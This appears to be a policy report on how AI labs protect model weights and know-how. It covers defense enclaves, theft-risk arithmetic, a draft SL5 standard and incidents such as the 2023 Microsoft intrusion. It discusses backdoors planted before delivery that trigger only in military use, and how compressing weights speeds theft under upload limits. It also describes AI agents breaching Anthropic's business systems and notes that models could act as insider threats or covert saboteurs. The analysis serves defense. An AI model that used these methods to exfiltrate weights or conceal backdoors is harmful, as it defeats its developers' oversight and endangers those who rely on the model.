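OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the most detail about security practices. For models with "High" capabilities, for example, several people must approve changes to critical infrastructure, and security teams must stage attacks on corporate, research and product systems. The framework also aligns OpenAI's security with FedRAMP, so some of this work may help OpenAI sell to the government. But ailabwatch complains in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework generally does not say how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

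For models with "Critical" capabilities, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as at release, so they have to cover the training cluster and research environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach that level, because of its hacking abilities. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework that sets this requirement before any model reached the "Critical" level, but in August 2026 it still described the update as future work.

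All three policies apply to systems that defense rules mostly don't cover. None currently includes a promise to stop a leading state intelligence service, although the DoD worries most about such attackers.

### The split between sales and research

Suppose the fictional lab's public-sector unit has a contract worth $100 million a year, the maximum annual average under OpenAI's two-year agreement from 2025. The DoD requires strict controls throughout the research environment, and the lab's 1,000 researchers lose 10% of their working time. At average pay of $500,000, that is $50 million of lost work a year, and the next model may come out late. The research managers miss their deadlines because of a contract that helps the public-sector managers meet their sales target.

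An enclave avoids this conflict. The public-sector unit can run it and pay for it out of the contract, and most researchers hardly notice it. Both sides can accept it without discussing whether the weights are safe, because the DoD has not made their safety a condition.

Anthropic describes a similar problem. It writes that its security goals require several parts of the company to collaborate and sometimes make sacrifices, and that the goals can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities. It publishes them partly to pressure itself to meet them.

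If a lab charged the public-sector unit for the researchers' lost time and did nothing else, the unit would push even harder for an enclave, since the DoD pays it nothing extra for a safer training cluster. The whole company benefits from a safer cluster, so the chief executive could pay for it from a central budget. The lab could also give research managers extra staff, more computing power or later deadlines to make up for the time their teams lose.

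A lab can also make security a condition of doing the research. When OpenAI raised its requirements in August, a significant number of Astra workloads had to stay paused until engineers moved them to more secure systems. This gives research teams an immediate reason to help with the move, but it works only if the company's leaders will accept delays.

Better tools can reduce the conflict between security and researchers' convenience. Anthropic's 2024 security plans included giving researchers convenient tools that did not require direct access to model weights. If researchers can run the same experiments through such tools, the lab becomes more secure with little disruption to their work.

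It would also help to know how much time strict controls take up. Anthropic has tried to find out by building prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company was skeptical in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had run workloads in the prototypes to test the effect on productivity, although it had done little on physical security. It had also begun to introduce some of the controls in its real systems and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. Its October update gave no figure for lost productivity. With one, sales and research managers could negotiate over a known loss.

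The two sides also need a place to negotiate, and they could use the change control board that ISACA recommends. It brings together engineering, security and compliance staff and a business manager who can decide which systems are in scope. An AI lab could add a research manager with equal authority, so that neither side could shift its burdens to the other unnoticed.

### How much credit do defense contracts deserve?

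Defense contracts create most of the pressure towards separate enclaves but little of the pressure towards company-wide security. A lab that gave up all its defense work would not need cleared staff or a defense subsidiary, and would face no liability for false statements to the DoD. It would still have to guard against theft and risks from its own models, satisfy commercial customers and comply with safety laws.

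The timing of the labs' policies supports this. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and had a detailed list of planned security controls by October 2024, before Claude was available on classified systems. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, and OpenAI published its current one two months before its first large DoD award. All three labs had made security commitments before their agreements with the DoD in June and July 2025. The prospect of defense work could still have influenced the policies, because a lab may improve its security in the hope of winning a contract.

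Defense work can also improve security beyond the enclave in less visible ways. Staff who attend classified briefings may learn which attacks to expect, and a lab may harden a shared login service because its enclave depends on it. But military use also makes a model more interesting to foreign spies, so some of the extra protection may only offset a risk that the contract created.

A defense contract could slow hardening elsewhere in the lab, because an enclave needs security engineers who could otherwise work on the training cluster. These engineers are scarce even at a large lab. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed its work on the secure research prototypes by more than four months to put the resources into company-wide improvements.

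A control outside the enclave counts as an effect of a contract if the lab would otherwise have introduced it later or not at all. An example would be a login service that a lab hardened for its enclave. OpenAI attributes its August changes to an incident and to its models' growing abilities, so they would not count.

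## Does securing the defense enclave protect the place where weights are made?

Securing the enclave does little directly to stop someone from stealing a lab's weights, because the originals and most of the copies are elsewhere. It also can't undo tampering that happened before the model reached the enclave. Work on an enclave can still improve security in the rest of the lab, an effect called spillover, but there is little evidence of this. In the best-documented case, at Microsoft, security improvements in one part of the company had not reached another part by the time spies exploited the weakness there.

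### A worked example of theft

The fictional lab's commercial environment holds the weights in its training cluster, research environment and commercial servers. Suppose that in a given year spies have a 20% chance of stealing the weights from the commercial environment and a 2% chance of stealing them from the defense enclave, which has fewer users and stricter controls. If the two risks are independent, the chance that neither theft happens is 80% × 98%, or 78.4%, so the chance of at least one theft is 21.6%.

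| Situation | Risk in the commercial environment | Risk in the enclave | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 2% | 21.6% |
| Enclave risk halved | 20% | 1% | 20.8% |
| Perfectly secure enclave | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Commercial risk halved | 10% | 2% | 11.8% |
| Commercial risk halved, but some attackers switch to the enclave | 10% | 4% | 13.6% |

Halving the enclave's risk lowers the total risk by 0.8 percentage points, while halving the commercial environment's risk lowers it by 9.8, about twelve times as much. To prevent theft of the weights, the lab should spend its next dollar on the enclave only if halving the risk there costs less than about a twelfth of what it costs to halve the commercial environment's risk.

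All these percentages are invented, and the result depends on the commercial environment being much easier to steal from. A copy outside the lab can also be the easier one to steal. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and Mistral, and both leaked after the developer had shared them with researchers or early customers. But those recipients did not have the controls of a classified network.

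The example also assumes the two risks are independent. If both environments use the same login service, one break-in could expose both copies. Some enclave thefts would then happen in years when spies had already taken the weights from the commercial environment, so a safer enclave would prevent even fewer losses.

Attackers may also change targets. The last row of the table allows for this by doubling the enclave's risk after the lab hardens everything else. The total is still far below the starting point.

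Finally, the example treats the two copies as equally valuable, but the enclave's copy may be older. The newest model also spends weeks or months on the training cluster before it is copied to the enclave. This makes the commercial environment the more valuable target.

The conclusion fails if the enclave holds a variant of the model that exists nowhere else. Suppose the defense staff train their copy further on classified documents. The new weights may reveal some of what was in those documents, and a spy could steal them only from the enclave. The yearly risk to that variant is 2%. Halving the enclave's risk lowers it to 1%, while hardening the commercial environment doesn't change it. A spy who broke into the training cluster would still get the original model, which has most of the variant's general abilities but not what the variant learned from the classified documents.

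A lab with such a variant therefore has two things to protect. As the DoD trains more models on its own data, an enclave protects more material that exists only inside it.

### Tampering before delivery

If a spy alters a model during training, the military may end up using the altered version, whereas theft would leave the military's copy working as before. The DoD therefore has a direct interest in the security of the training cluster, even if it doesn't care whether a lab loses its commercial property.

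An attacker could alter the training data, the training code or a saved version of the weights before the lab finishes the model. The lab then sends a copy to the enclave, normally with a digital signature that lets the recipient check that nobody changed the file on the way. If the tampering happened before the lab signed the file, the altered model will still pass this check.

The tests before installation should catch a model that has become generally worse, but they are less likely to catch a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. To catch one, testers would have to come across the trigger or find signs of the backdoor in the weights.

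The enclave can limit the damage. For instance, a model on an air-gapped network can't send secrets to a foreign server. But it could still leave an important report out of a summary or fail to point out a software flaw, and the people relying on it might not notice.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of undetected tampering is 1% before delivery and 0.1% inside the enclave. The military's total risk is about 1.1%, and a perfectly secure enclave would reduce it only to 1%. Tests that caught half of the earlier tampering would reduce the total risk to about 0.6%, and better security at the training cluster could reduce it further. Even a perfectly secure enclave leaves most of the risk in place whenever tampering is more likely before delivery than after it.

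An attacker who wants to harm the military this way has a problem that a thief does not, because the lab's staff and commercial customers use the same model, often in huge numbers, and might notice something odd. A backdoor whose trigger appears only in military work would mostly go unnoticed by them.

Thiergart expects sabotage to become a bigger threat as AI does more AI research. If two countries are nearly tied in AI development, each has less reason to steal the other's models and more reason to disrupt them. Covert sabotage might take effect only gradually, so a lab could waste time and computing power before it understood why its models were underperforming. Thiergart also regards AI models as a new kind of insider threat. A model that helps train its successor has access that a foreign spy would want.

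RAND's security levels don't measure protection against any of this, because its report covers only the theft of weights, not their integrity. Many measures, such as limiting who can log in to the cluster, help against both theft and tampering. Others help mainly against theft. For example, a cap on how much data can leave a training cluster makes it hard to copy terabytes of weights, but it doesn't stop someone from adding a few files to the training data. A lab could therefore meet SL4 and still send the military an altered model.

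The DoD raised the possibility of hidden backdoors when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, but the concern applies to every lab that supplies the DoD.

### The case for spillover

The theft example assumes that securing the enclave changes nothing outside it. Someone who favors enclaves could object that this is unrealistic, because the lab is one company with one security team.

Suppose the fictional lab hardens its login service and monitoring for the enclave, and the same systems protect the training cluster. Some of the 150 government-vetted defense staff also work on commercial models. The lab's security chief attends classified briefings on how foreign intelligence services operate and sets priorities accordingly. Software suppliers have to meet higher standards to serve the enclave, and they sell the same improved products to the rest of the lab.

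These effects could be small and still matter. If together they cut the theft risk in the commercial environment by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, the chance of at least one theft would fall from 21.6% to 19.6%. That is a bigger improvement than a perfectly secure enclave would bring. Spillover could therefore be the main way an enclave protects the weights.

How much a lab benefits from securing a defense enclave depends partly on who runs the enclave. Amazon and Palantir hosted Anthropic's models for the DoD, so they did much of the security work and would get much of the benefit. A lab that hosts its own models, as Google can, has more to gain.

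### Shared login and monitoring systems

Shared login systems can spread weaknesses as well as strengths between parts of a company. The clearest case is the intrusion into Microsoft's email service in May and June 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and industry experts, investigated it in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

A group linked to the Chinese government had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft used to certify that a user had logged in. The key dated from 2016 and was for consumer accounts, but because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's email service also accepted it for company and government accounts. The intruders read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department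 alone.

The Board concluded that without the flaw, the intrusion would not have affected accounts at the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other organization. A weakness in a consumer system affected the government only because the separation between consumer and government systems had failed.

The key's history is a direct example of spillover that came too late. Microsoft had automated replacing old keys in its system for organizations and intended to do the same for consumers, but hadn't by 2023. It replaced consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process contributed to a major outage. Microsoft started issuing consumer keys from the safer infrastructure it had built for organizations only after the intrusion.

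The Board found that the government's security requirements did not consistently include sound management of such keys, so complying with them would not necessarily have prevented the problem. Similarly, a lab's enclave could pass an assessment even if the login service it shares with the training cluster had a serious weakness.

When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still could not say how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft suspected a link to a 2021 intrusion, in which the same group entered its corporate network through the compromised device of an engineer from a newly acquired company, but it had no direct evidence. The case is therefore a weak basis for judging whether a poorly secured office network leads to the theft of a company's most closely guarded secrets, though it is good evidence of what a stolen key can open.

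It also has limits as a guide to AI labs. The intruders stole email that users could reach over the internet, whereas a lab may keep weights on a restricted cluster or data on an air-gapped network. A lab can avoid the same failure by giving its enclave a completely separate login system, but hardening that system then does nothing to protect the training cluster. Labs face this trade-off with every shared system, since the connections that let security improvements spill over can also give an intruder a way in.

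A team that gains experience monitoring the enclave could also get better at monitoring the training cluster, but only if the lab collects the right records there. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the 2023 intrusion, because it had paid for more detailed logs and written its own alerts. The Commerce Department had not bought those logs, and Microsoft could not recreate them for the period before it switched them on.

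The DFARS clause gives a lab no particular reason to secure the cluster where it trains its models, because the duty to report incidents doesn't normally extend to a cluster without CUI. According to the legal site JD Supra, the clause generally doesn't appear in contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products. If a lab sold an unmodified commercial model that way, the clause would require no security work that could also protect the training cluster.

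### Vetted staff

Vetting the defense staff does little to stop insiders in the rest of the lab. If every employee of the fictional lab were equally likely to steal the weights and vetting were perfect, screening 150 of 4,000 people would reduce the risk by less than 4%. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design. Background checks on a separate defense team would not have covered an engineer outside it.

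Vetting would matter more if the lab focused it on the people with the most access. If only 50 employees could copy the weights and all of them had clearances, the benefit could be substantial. But many of those people may be foreign nationals, who can't get clearances. The industrial security rule also requires companies to limit clearance requests to employees who need them for classified work, so a lab can't use the system for general screening.

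Cleared employees don't guarantee security even in the systems they are supposed to protect. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that for nearly a decade, Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the DoD's cloud systems. The DoD requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. To satisfy this requirement, Microsoft had US staff with clearances, known as digital escorts, supervise the engineers' sessions. The escorts often lacked the technical knowledge to tell whether the engineers were doing anything harmful.

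The arrangement had passed official review. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft submitted in February 2025. The plan mentioned escorts for unscreened workers but did not mention that some of those workers were foreigners in other countries. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the DoD, called it a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor". Companies also hire and pay the outside assessors who check their plans, although Microsoft's assessor, Kratos, denies that this influences its work.

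ProPublica reported a serious exposure but no known theft. Microsoft said it monitored the sessions closely and had other safeguards. It stopped using engineers in China for this work.

AI labs could easily end up in a similar position. They depend heavily on foreign researchers, and few of their cleared staff will understand every part of a frontier model. A cleared engineer can move the weights into an enclave without being able to tell what uncleared colleagues, or someone using their accounts, had done to the model.

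The DoD's response also covered only its own systems. In September 2025, it banned suppliers from using China-based staff to work on the department's computers and required records of maintenance by foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). The ban did not cover the systems that Microsoft runs for its other customers. A similar rule for AI labs would not cover their training clusters.

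### Threat briefings

Government briefings could help a lab protect its weights if they contained information it didn't already have. The labs' July 2025 agreements with the DoD provide for briefings on threats, and a warning about a particular foreign group could be more useful than months of general preparation. But staff who hear classified details can't share them with uncleared colleagues, who may be the ones running the training cluster.

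A company can also know about a threat and still fail to defend against it. In 2009, Chinese hackers broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies in a campaign called Operation Aurora. Investigators later linked the campaign to the group behind the 2023 Microsoft intrusion. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google responded by rebuilding its login systems and overhauling its infrastructure security, and other large cloud providers also strengthened theirs. Microsoft knew about the attacks but did not modernize its older systems enough.

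Microsoft was a major government supplier and had its own team tracking foreign hackers. The Board attributed the difference to a corporate culture that gave security too low a priority. A lab whose leaders think security matters only inside the enclave could make the same mistake, however many briefings they receive.

### Suppliers

Defense rules also apply to a lab's suppliers, but mainly to those that handle defense information or protect the systems that hold it. Companies that make the lab's sales or recruitment software usually do neither.

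In October 2026, outsiders got into Anthropic through third-party software. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, was looking for weaknesses under Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays researchers who report them. According to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to get in.

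凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese-language article relaying Washington Post reporting, gives the fullest account of how Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal systems. According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into the lab's own software, then turned to commercial products that Anthropic and many other companies use for administration and sales. It reached meeting records, salary details and internal messages in which staff discussed advanced AI models. Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach its AI systems' code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

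The two companies disagree about what the intrusion means. Cathedral described a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defenses around some of America's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic said Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the program's rules and did not fully disclose what it had done. Each company has an interest in its own version. Cathedral, for example, sells security tools. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request. He thought the problem was real and common to many companies, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

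Anthropic had a top secret facility clearance and had supplied models for classified networks since late 2024, but this had not made its ordinary business software safe from this intrusion. That counts against the spillover argument, though it is only one case, and the weaknesses might have been worse without the defense work.

Cathedral did not reach the weights, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that Anthropic keeps some separation between its business systems and its models. A lab would want that separation with or without a defense contract. But Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, and it lost that access once Anthropic responded. A foreign intelligence service might have stayed quiet and kept looking for a way further in. The internal messages themselves could also have been valuable if they revealed research techniques.

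Six months earlier, unauthorized users went through a different kind of supplier to reach Mythos, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organizations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they used the credentials of a worker at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, along with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. Anthropic said there was no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems.

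Using a model through someone else's account is much less serious than copying its weights. But the incident involved a contractor with access to one of the lab's most sensitive models, and defense rules would not normally cover such a contractor.

Cloud providers are the suppliers most likely to produce spillover. If a provider strengthens its data centers to win defense business, a lab that trains models in the same data centers may benefit without doing anything. This is more likely with Google than with Amazon or Microsoft, which keep government customers in separate regions.

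### Do defense rules improve contractors' wider security?

A good test of spillover would compare breaches in the systems that the rules don't cover, before and after companies took on defense work. The evidence from defense contractors instead mostly concerns whether they follow the rules at all.

Defense contractors often don't meet the DoD's cybersecurity requirements. IT Brew's *Virtually no defense contractors are meeting the DoD’s cybersecurity standards* (2022) reported on a survey promoted by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. CyberSheath's chief executive said that contractors were largely failing to meet mandatory requirements, and 88% of those surveyed had suffered losses from a cyber incident. A DoD study described in PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* found that small contractors were struggling and that larger ones were doing worse than they believed. Large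 companies also tended to give their subcontractors a lot of data they didn't need.

These findings weaken the argument for spillover, because a company that hasn't secured its defense systems has little good practice to spread. They apply less to AI labs, which have far more money and technical skill than a typical parts supplier.

Research on accounting is more encouraging. Samuels (2018) argues that government monitoring leads contractors to improve their internal information systems, which should then improve what they report to investors. A lab's security could improve in the same way if the DoD's demands led it to build a better inventory of its systems or process for approving changes. But a company's accounts combine records from all its divisions, so better records in one division improve the whole, whereas an enclave is designed to keep systems separate.

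In Inside Cybersecurity's *Lawyers say acquisition rule will drive cybersecurity beyond vendor community* (2024), Evan Wolff of Crowell & Moring predicts that applying defense-quality requirements to all government contractors will have a "trickle-down effect on the private sector". His prediction is about rules for all government contractors, so it doesn't imply that one lab's enclave will make its training cluster safer.

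Microsoft eventually improved security across the company. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that Microsoft had made a significant effort to replace outdated technology and improve its basic security. The company announced its main program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, less than five months after the State Department reported the intrusion. Microsoft had been subject to federal cloud security rules for years by then, but the immediate pressure came from a public failure that had exposed senior officials' email.

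## What would it take to secure the training clusters and research environment to defense grade?

To protect frontier development as strictly as a defense enclave, a lab would have to move it onto a network with no outside connections, house that network in buildings built like SCIFs, and vet the people who work there. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with AI labs, data center operators and government security specialists, published a draft standard for this in March 2026. Labs would need years to prepare for much of it, and none is publicly known to meet it. Less demanding standards for AI data centers are also unfinished. The DoD has a separate plan to train models on classified data, but the added security would start only after a lab has made the base model, the general-purpose model that later training adapts.

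### How the draft SL5 standard works

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting a lab from the most capable states, the attackers at the top of RAND's five-level scale. It is written for a lab close to automating AI research. Such a lab would gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, so the draft focuses on development and internal use.

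The lab decides which of its models are capable enough to need SL5 ("covered models"). It also has to protect research and software that could help a rival build comparable models, and the data that goes into and comes out of the covered models. Unlike RAND's original levels, the draft also covers tampering and outages.

The design has two layers. The first is an air-gapped network where the lab develops, trains and internally uses its models. The network can link several sites, such as a data center and an office in San Francisco. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

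Inside that network, the lab then sets up weight enclaves. These contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights of covered models, for example to train them, run them or study their inner workings. A weight enclave runs as little software as possible, and hardware at its boundary limits how much data can leave.

Securing the training clusters and research environment to defense grade falls between building an enclave and upgrading the whole company. It separates part of the company from the rest, as a defense enclave does, but that part is the lab's main research operation instead of a small team with one customer. Unlike a company-wide upgrade, it leaves out email, sales and other ordinary business. In the fictional lab, the five zones would change roughly as follows.

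| Zone | Position under the draft | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Office systems | Outside the air-gapped network | No network path to covered models or protected research |
| Research environment | Inside the air-gapped network | No internet; work that needs direct access to the weights moves to a weight enclave |
| Training cluster | Weight enclave | Only tested and signed code; a hardware limit on outgoing data |
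| Commercial serving | Outside the air-gapped network | No covered models |
| Defense enclave | Separate | Its copy of a covered model would need SL5 protection too |

The last two rows are inferences from the ban on outside connections. Customers can't reach a model on an air-gapped network, so a lab that sold access to a covered model would have to put a copy on less protected servers. It could keep its strongest models for internal use and sell weaker ones, or accept that SL5 protection ends when it releases a model. The DoD's copy raises the same problem. The full standard will add to the DoD's IL6 requirements, so an enclave that met only IL6 would fall short of SL5.

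Version 0.1 covers only the measures that take longest to prepare, such as constructing buildings and getting security features into chips. Its acknowledgments include security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, but their contributions do not mean that they or their companies endorse it.

### A researcher's day

Suppose a researcher at the fictional lab wants to find out why the newest model gets some physics questions wrong. She leaves her phone outside the office, because the draft bans wireless devices, and enters through interlocking doors that stop anyone from following her in. The office has no cameras or microphones, so she can't join a video call. Her computer connects by cable to the air-gapped network. To look something up online, she has to leave the secure area and use another machine.

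She first sends the model questions from her desk. The requests and answers cross the boundary of the weight enclave, but the weights stay inside. She also tests some ideas on a less sensitive model. For these experiments, she can change her code and run it immediately without full human review, as long as it runs in a confined environment with few privileges. Covered models can also design and write experiments, and their code runs under the same conditions.

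In the afternoon, she wants to examine the newest model's weights directly. In an ordinary research environment, she might type a line of code, look at the result, then decide what to type next. The draft prohibits this interactive coding inside a weight enclave. Instead, she writes the whole analysis outside, tries it on the less sensitive model and submits it for testing. When it passes, the lab signs it digitally, because the enclave's machines run only signed programs. The program then sends out a short summary of its results, because sending everything would use too much of the enclave's outgoing capacity.

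If she finds a mistake, she has to submit the program again. If testing and signing took two hours, she could make at most four attempts in an eight-hour day, compared with perhaps dozens in an interactive session. The two hours are an assumption, since the draft includes no estimate of the delay. Automated tests might shorten the delay considerably.

She also needs a public dataset for her next experiment. Someone downloads it to a staging area physically separate from the lab's internal systems, and software checks it for material designed to manipulate or sabotage an AI model. If the software flags something, the data stays in quarantine, where a person may review it. Two authorized people must approve each of the more sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one of them must have the highest level of vetting.

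### How an outbound limit slows theft

The limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report based partly on interviews with security experts, terabytes of weights are impossible to memorize or pass on in conversation, and harder to smuggle out unnoticed than smaller secrets.

Greenblatt (2024) explained in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that if a lab lets the connection out of a group of servers carry only a small amount of data a day, an attacker who takes complete control of the servers still can't send out the weights quickly. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that Anthropic already uses such limits in its ASL-3 security measures. The draft SL5 standard requires hardware to enforce the limit, so that it still works if an intruder controls the software without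 being noticed.

The shortest time a theft over the network could take is:

Size of the weight file ÷ (daily limit × share of the capacity the thief can use)

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* uses a limit of 100 gigabytes a day as an illustration. At that rate, stealing a 2-terabyte (2,000-gigabyte) file would take 20 days if the thief could use all the capacity.

A thief could also make the file smaller first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could compress weights much further than developers normally do, so a lab needs to allow for this when it sets the limit. The last column of the table assumes, as an example, that the thief shrinks the file to a tenth of its size.

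| Outbound limit | Time to steal the full file | Time to steal the compressed file |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a connection of 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 20 days | 2 days |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days | 20 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | About 5.5 years | 200 days |

In practice, legitimate traffic would take up some of the capacity. If the thief could use only a tenth of each daily limit without attracting attention, the theft would take ten times as long.

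A slower theft also gives the lab more time to notice. If the lab had a 1% chance of detecting the thief each day, a theft that took 20 days would succeed about 82% of the time, and one that took 200 days about 13%. The limit therefore works much better for a lab that also monitors its systems well.

A lab can't set the limit below the amount of data it needs to send out. This is a serious constraint on servers with many paying customers, but less of one on a weight enclave that only the lab's own researchers use. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the lab could send out less data by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, or moving data-heavy systems into the enclave.

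The draft doesn't recommend a particular limit and lists the right threshold as an open question. The method also works only if the weights are much larger than everything the enclave needs to send out. If researchers needed to export terabytes of results, the lab would have to find another way to protect the weights. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, which is one reason the draft has strict rules for buildings and staff.

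### Why each weight enclave has to stay in one facility

A lab can have several weight enclaves at different sites, but it can't connect them directly over a network. Any transfer too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives. A fast link between two sites would give intruders another way to steal the weights. The task force also isn't sure that any long-distance link can be made safe from the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row.

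This rule is a problem for labs that train one model at several sites. In a common method, each site calculates weight changes from different data, and the sites then combine their changes so that they all continue with the same updated model. A full set of changes can be about as large as the model. For a 2-terabyte model, sending one set at 100 gigabytes a day would take 20 days, and ordinary training may require thousands of exchanges.

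The task force acknowledges that training across several sites may not be feasible under this rule. It suggests one approach for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, but calls the idea speculative. The sites could train separately and exchange their changes once a day on encrypted drives. A 30-day run would then have only about 30 exchanges, so the method would have to work with far fewer updates than usual.

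Otherwise, the lab has to fit the whole training run into one facility with enough chips, electricity and cooling. It would have to decide this when it chose the site, perhaps years before training the model. A lab that had already spread its chips over several data centers might have to build a new one.

### Buildings, chips and staff

The buildings follow the government's construction rules for SCIFs. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with soundproofing and shielding against radio signals. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them. The draft also requires extra shielding around the racks of machines that work with covered models, because a computer's electrical activity can reveal what it is processing.

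The measures a lab needs depend on the threat. A lab worried only about the theft of weights and encryption keys could follow fewer SCIF rules than one that also wanted to prevent sabotage and the theft of research methods.

Every room with access to the air-gapped network has to meet these rules, including researchers' offices. If the fictional lab's 1,000 researchers need 150 square feet each, their offices would cost about $264 million. This estimate uses the DoD's 2026 price of $503 a square foot for a large office building and the Army Corps of Engineers' 2012 percentages for a fully shielded SCIF. It is rough because the percentages come from a much smaller building, and it doesn't include the data center.

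The lab's chief security officer or site security manager could approve the facility, whereas a real SCIF needs government accreditation. The task force asks whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A company that needs to start a training run has more reason to approve a flawed building than a government accreditor does.

The chips have to protect the weights even from the computers they are installed in. For example, they must be able to block the host computer from reading their memory and to encrypt the data they send to each other. Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips don't do everything SL5 requires. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends partly on a protected area of the host computer's processor, and commercial security designs generally aren't meant to stop physical attacks. Chipmakers have to add such features before they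 finalize a design, so a lab can't order them when it needs them.

The task force proposes five sensitivity levels for staff. Everyone would fill out a background questionnaire modeled on the one for US government clearances, and people at the two highest levels would also be interviewed. The lab would screen them again every 13 to 18 months. People at the third level and above would have to report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth and fifth would also have to report travel. People at the fifth level, who are custodians of the weights, would accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

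The rules for entering secure areas may be the hardest to apply. Only people at the fifth level can enter without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. But every computer on the air-gapped network must be in a secure area, so most researchers would need either the highest vetting or a constant escort. If one custodian could escort five people, the fictional lab would need about 167 custodians among its 1,000 researchers. The draft doesn't set such a ratio, and a later version might relax the rule for offices.

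### How can a lab protect its know-how?

A limit on outbound data does almost nothing to protect research methods. At 1 gigabyte a day, a 2-terabyte weight file would take about five and a half years to leave the enclave, but a 100-kilobyte document explaining a new training method would take about nine seconds.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate what it would take to protect such know-how, using a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts. They identify 44 ways to steal it. Workshop participants were most concerned about methods that target people, such as bribery, placing a spy on the staff, or getting an employee to talk too freely. They also thought amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

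The know-how is valuable because better methods reduce the computing power a lab needs. From 2012 to 2023, improved algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods were 16 months behind would need four times as much computing power to match a leading lab. Stealing the missing methods could close much of that gap.

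The report's central principle is compartmentalization, dividing know-how so that each person can learn only the part they need. This begins at the second of the report's five levels, since the first adds only a few basic measures.

| Level | How the lab divides its know-how | Examples of other measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Teams informally share sensitive research only with those who need it | Security training; exit procedures for departing staff |
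| 3 | Formal compartments with code names, access lists and separate nondisclosure agreements | Sensitivity labels on documents; software that watches for unusual behavior by staff |
| 4 | Encryption and operating systems enforce the boundaries between compartments | Limits on remote work and foreign travel; no AI coding assistants that run on outside servers |
| 5 | Nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments | No remote work on protected know-how; living quarters on site |

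Suppose the fictional lab has separate compartments for preparing training data, designing models and training finished models for particular skills. A spy in one compartment could steal that team's methods but would not automatically learn the other teams' methods. But compartments can also slow research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. A data researcher might not hear that the design team has already solved the problem she is stuck on.

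The two plans fit together only partly. The draft SL5 standard lists research methods among the assets a lab must protect, and its air gap and vetting help keep them inside the lab. But its weight enclaves divide the network by who needs the weights, not by research topic. Much of the know-how would be in the less restricted area where researchers try out ideas, so the lab would need compartments there too to limit what one disloyal researcher could steal.

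A lab could, for example, protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2 if it thought spies were more interested in the weights. Experts disagreed about whether the higher levels were worth their cost, though both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strong security would be expensive. Some traditional cybersecurity specialists doubted the value of measures such as soundproofing and radio shielding, which most participants from the intelligence community considered essential against foreign states.

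### SL3 and other steps labs could take sooner

Two less ambitious efforts could help labs before SL5 is practical. One is a standard for SL3, the level meant to stop cybercriminals and insiders. NIST (2026) lists a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard", by Jair Aguirre of RAND, on the agenda for a July workshop on AI data center security. RAND does not appear to have published the standard, so it is unclear how it differs from the SL3 measures in *Securing AI Model Weights*.

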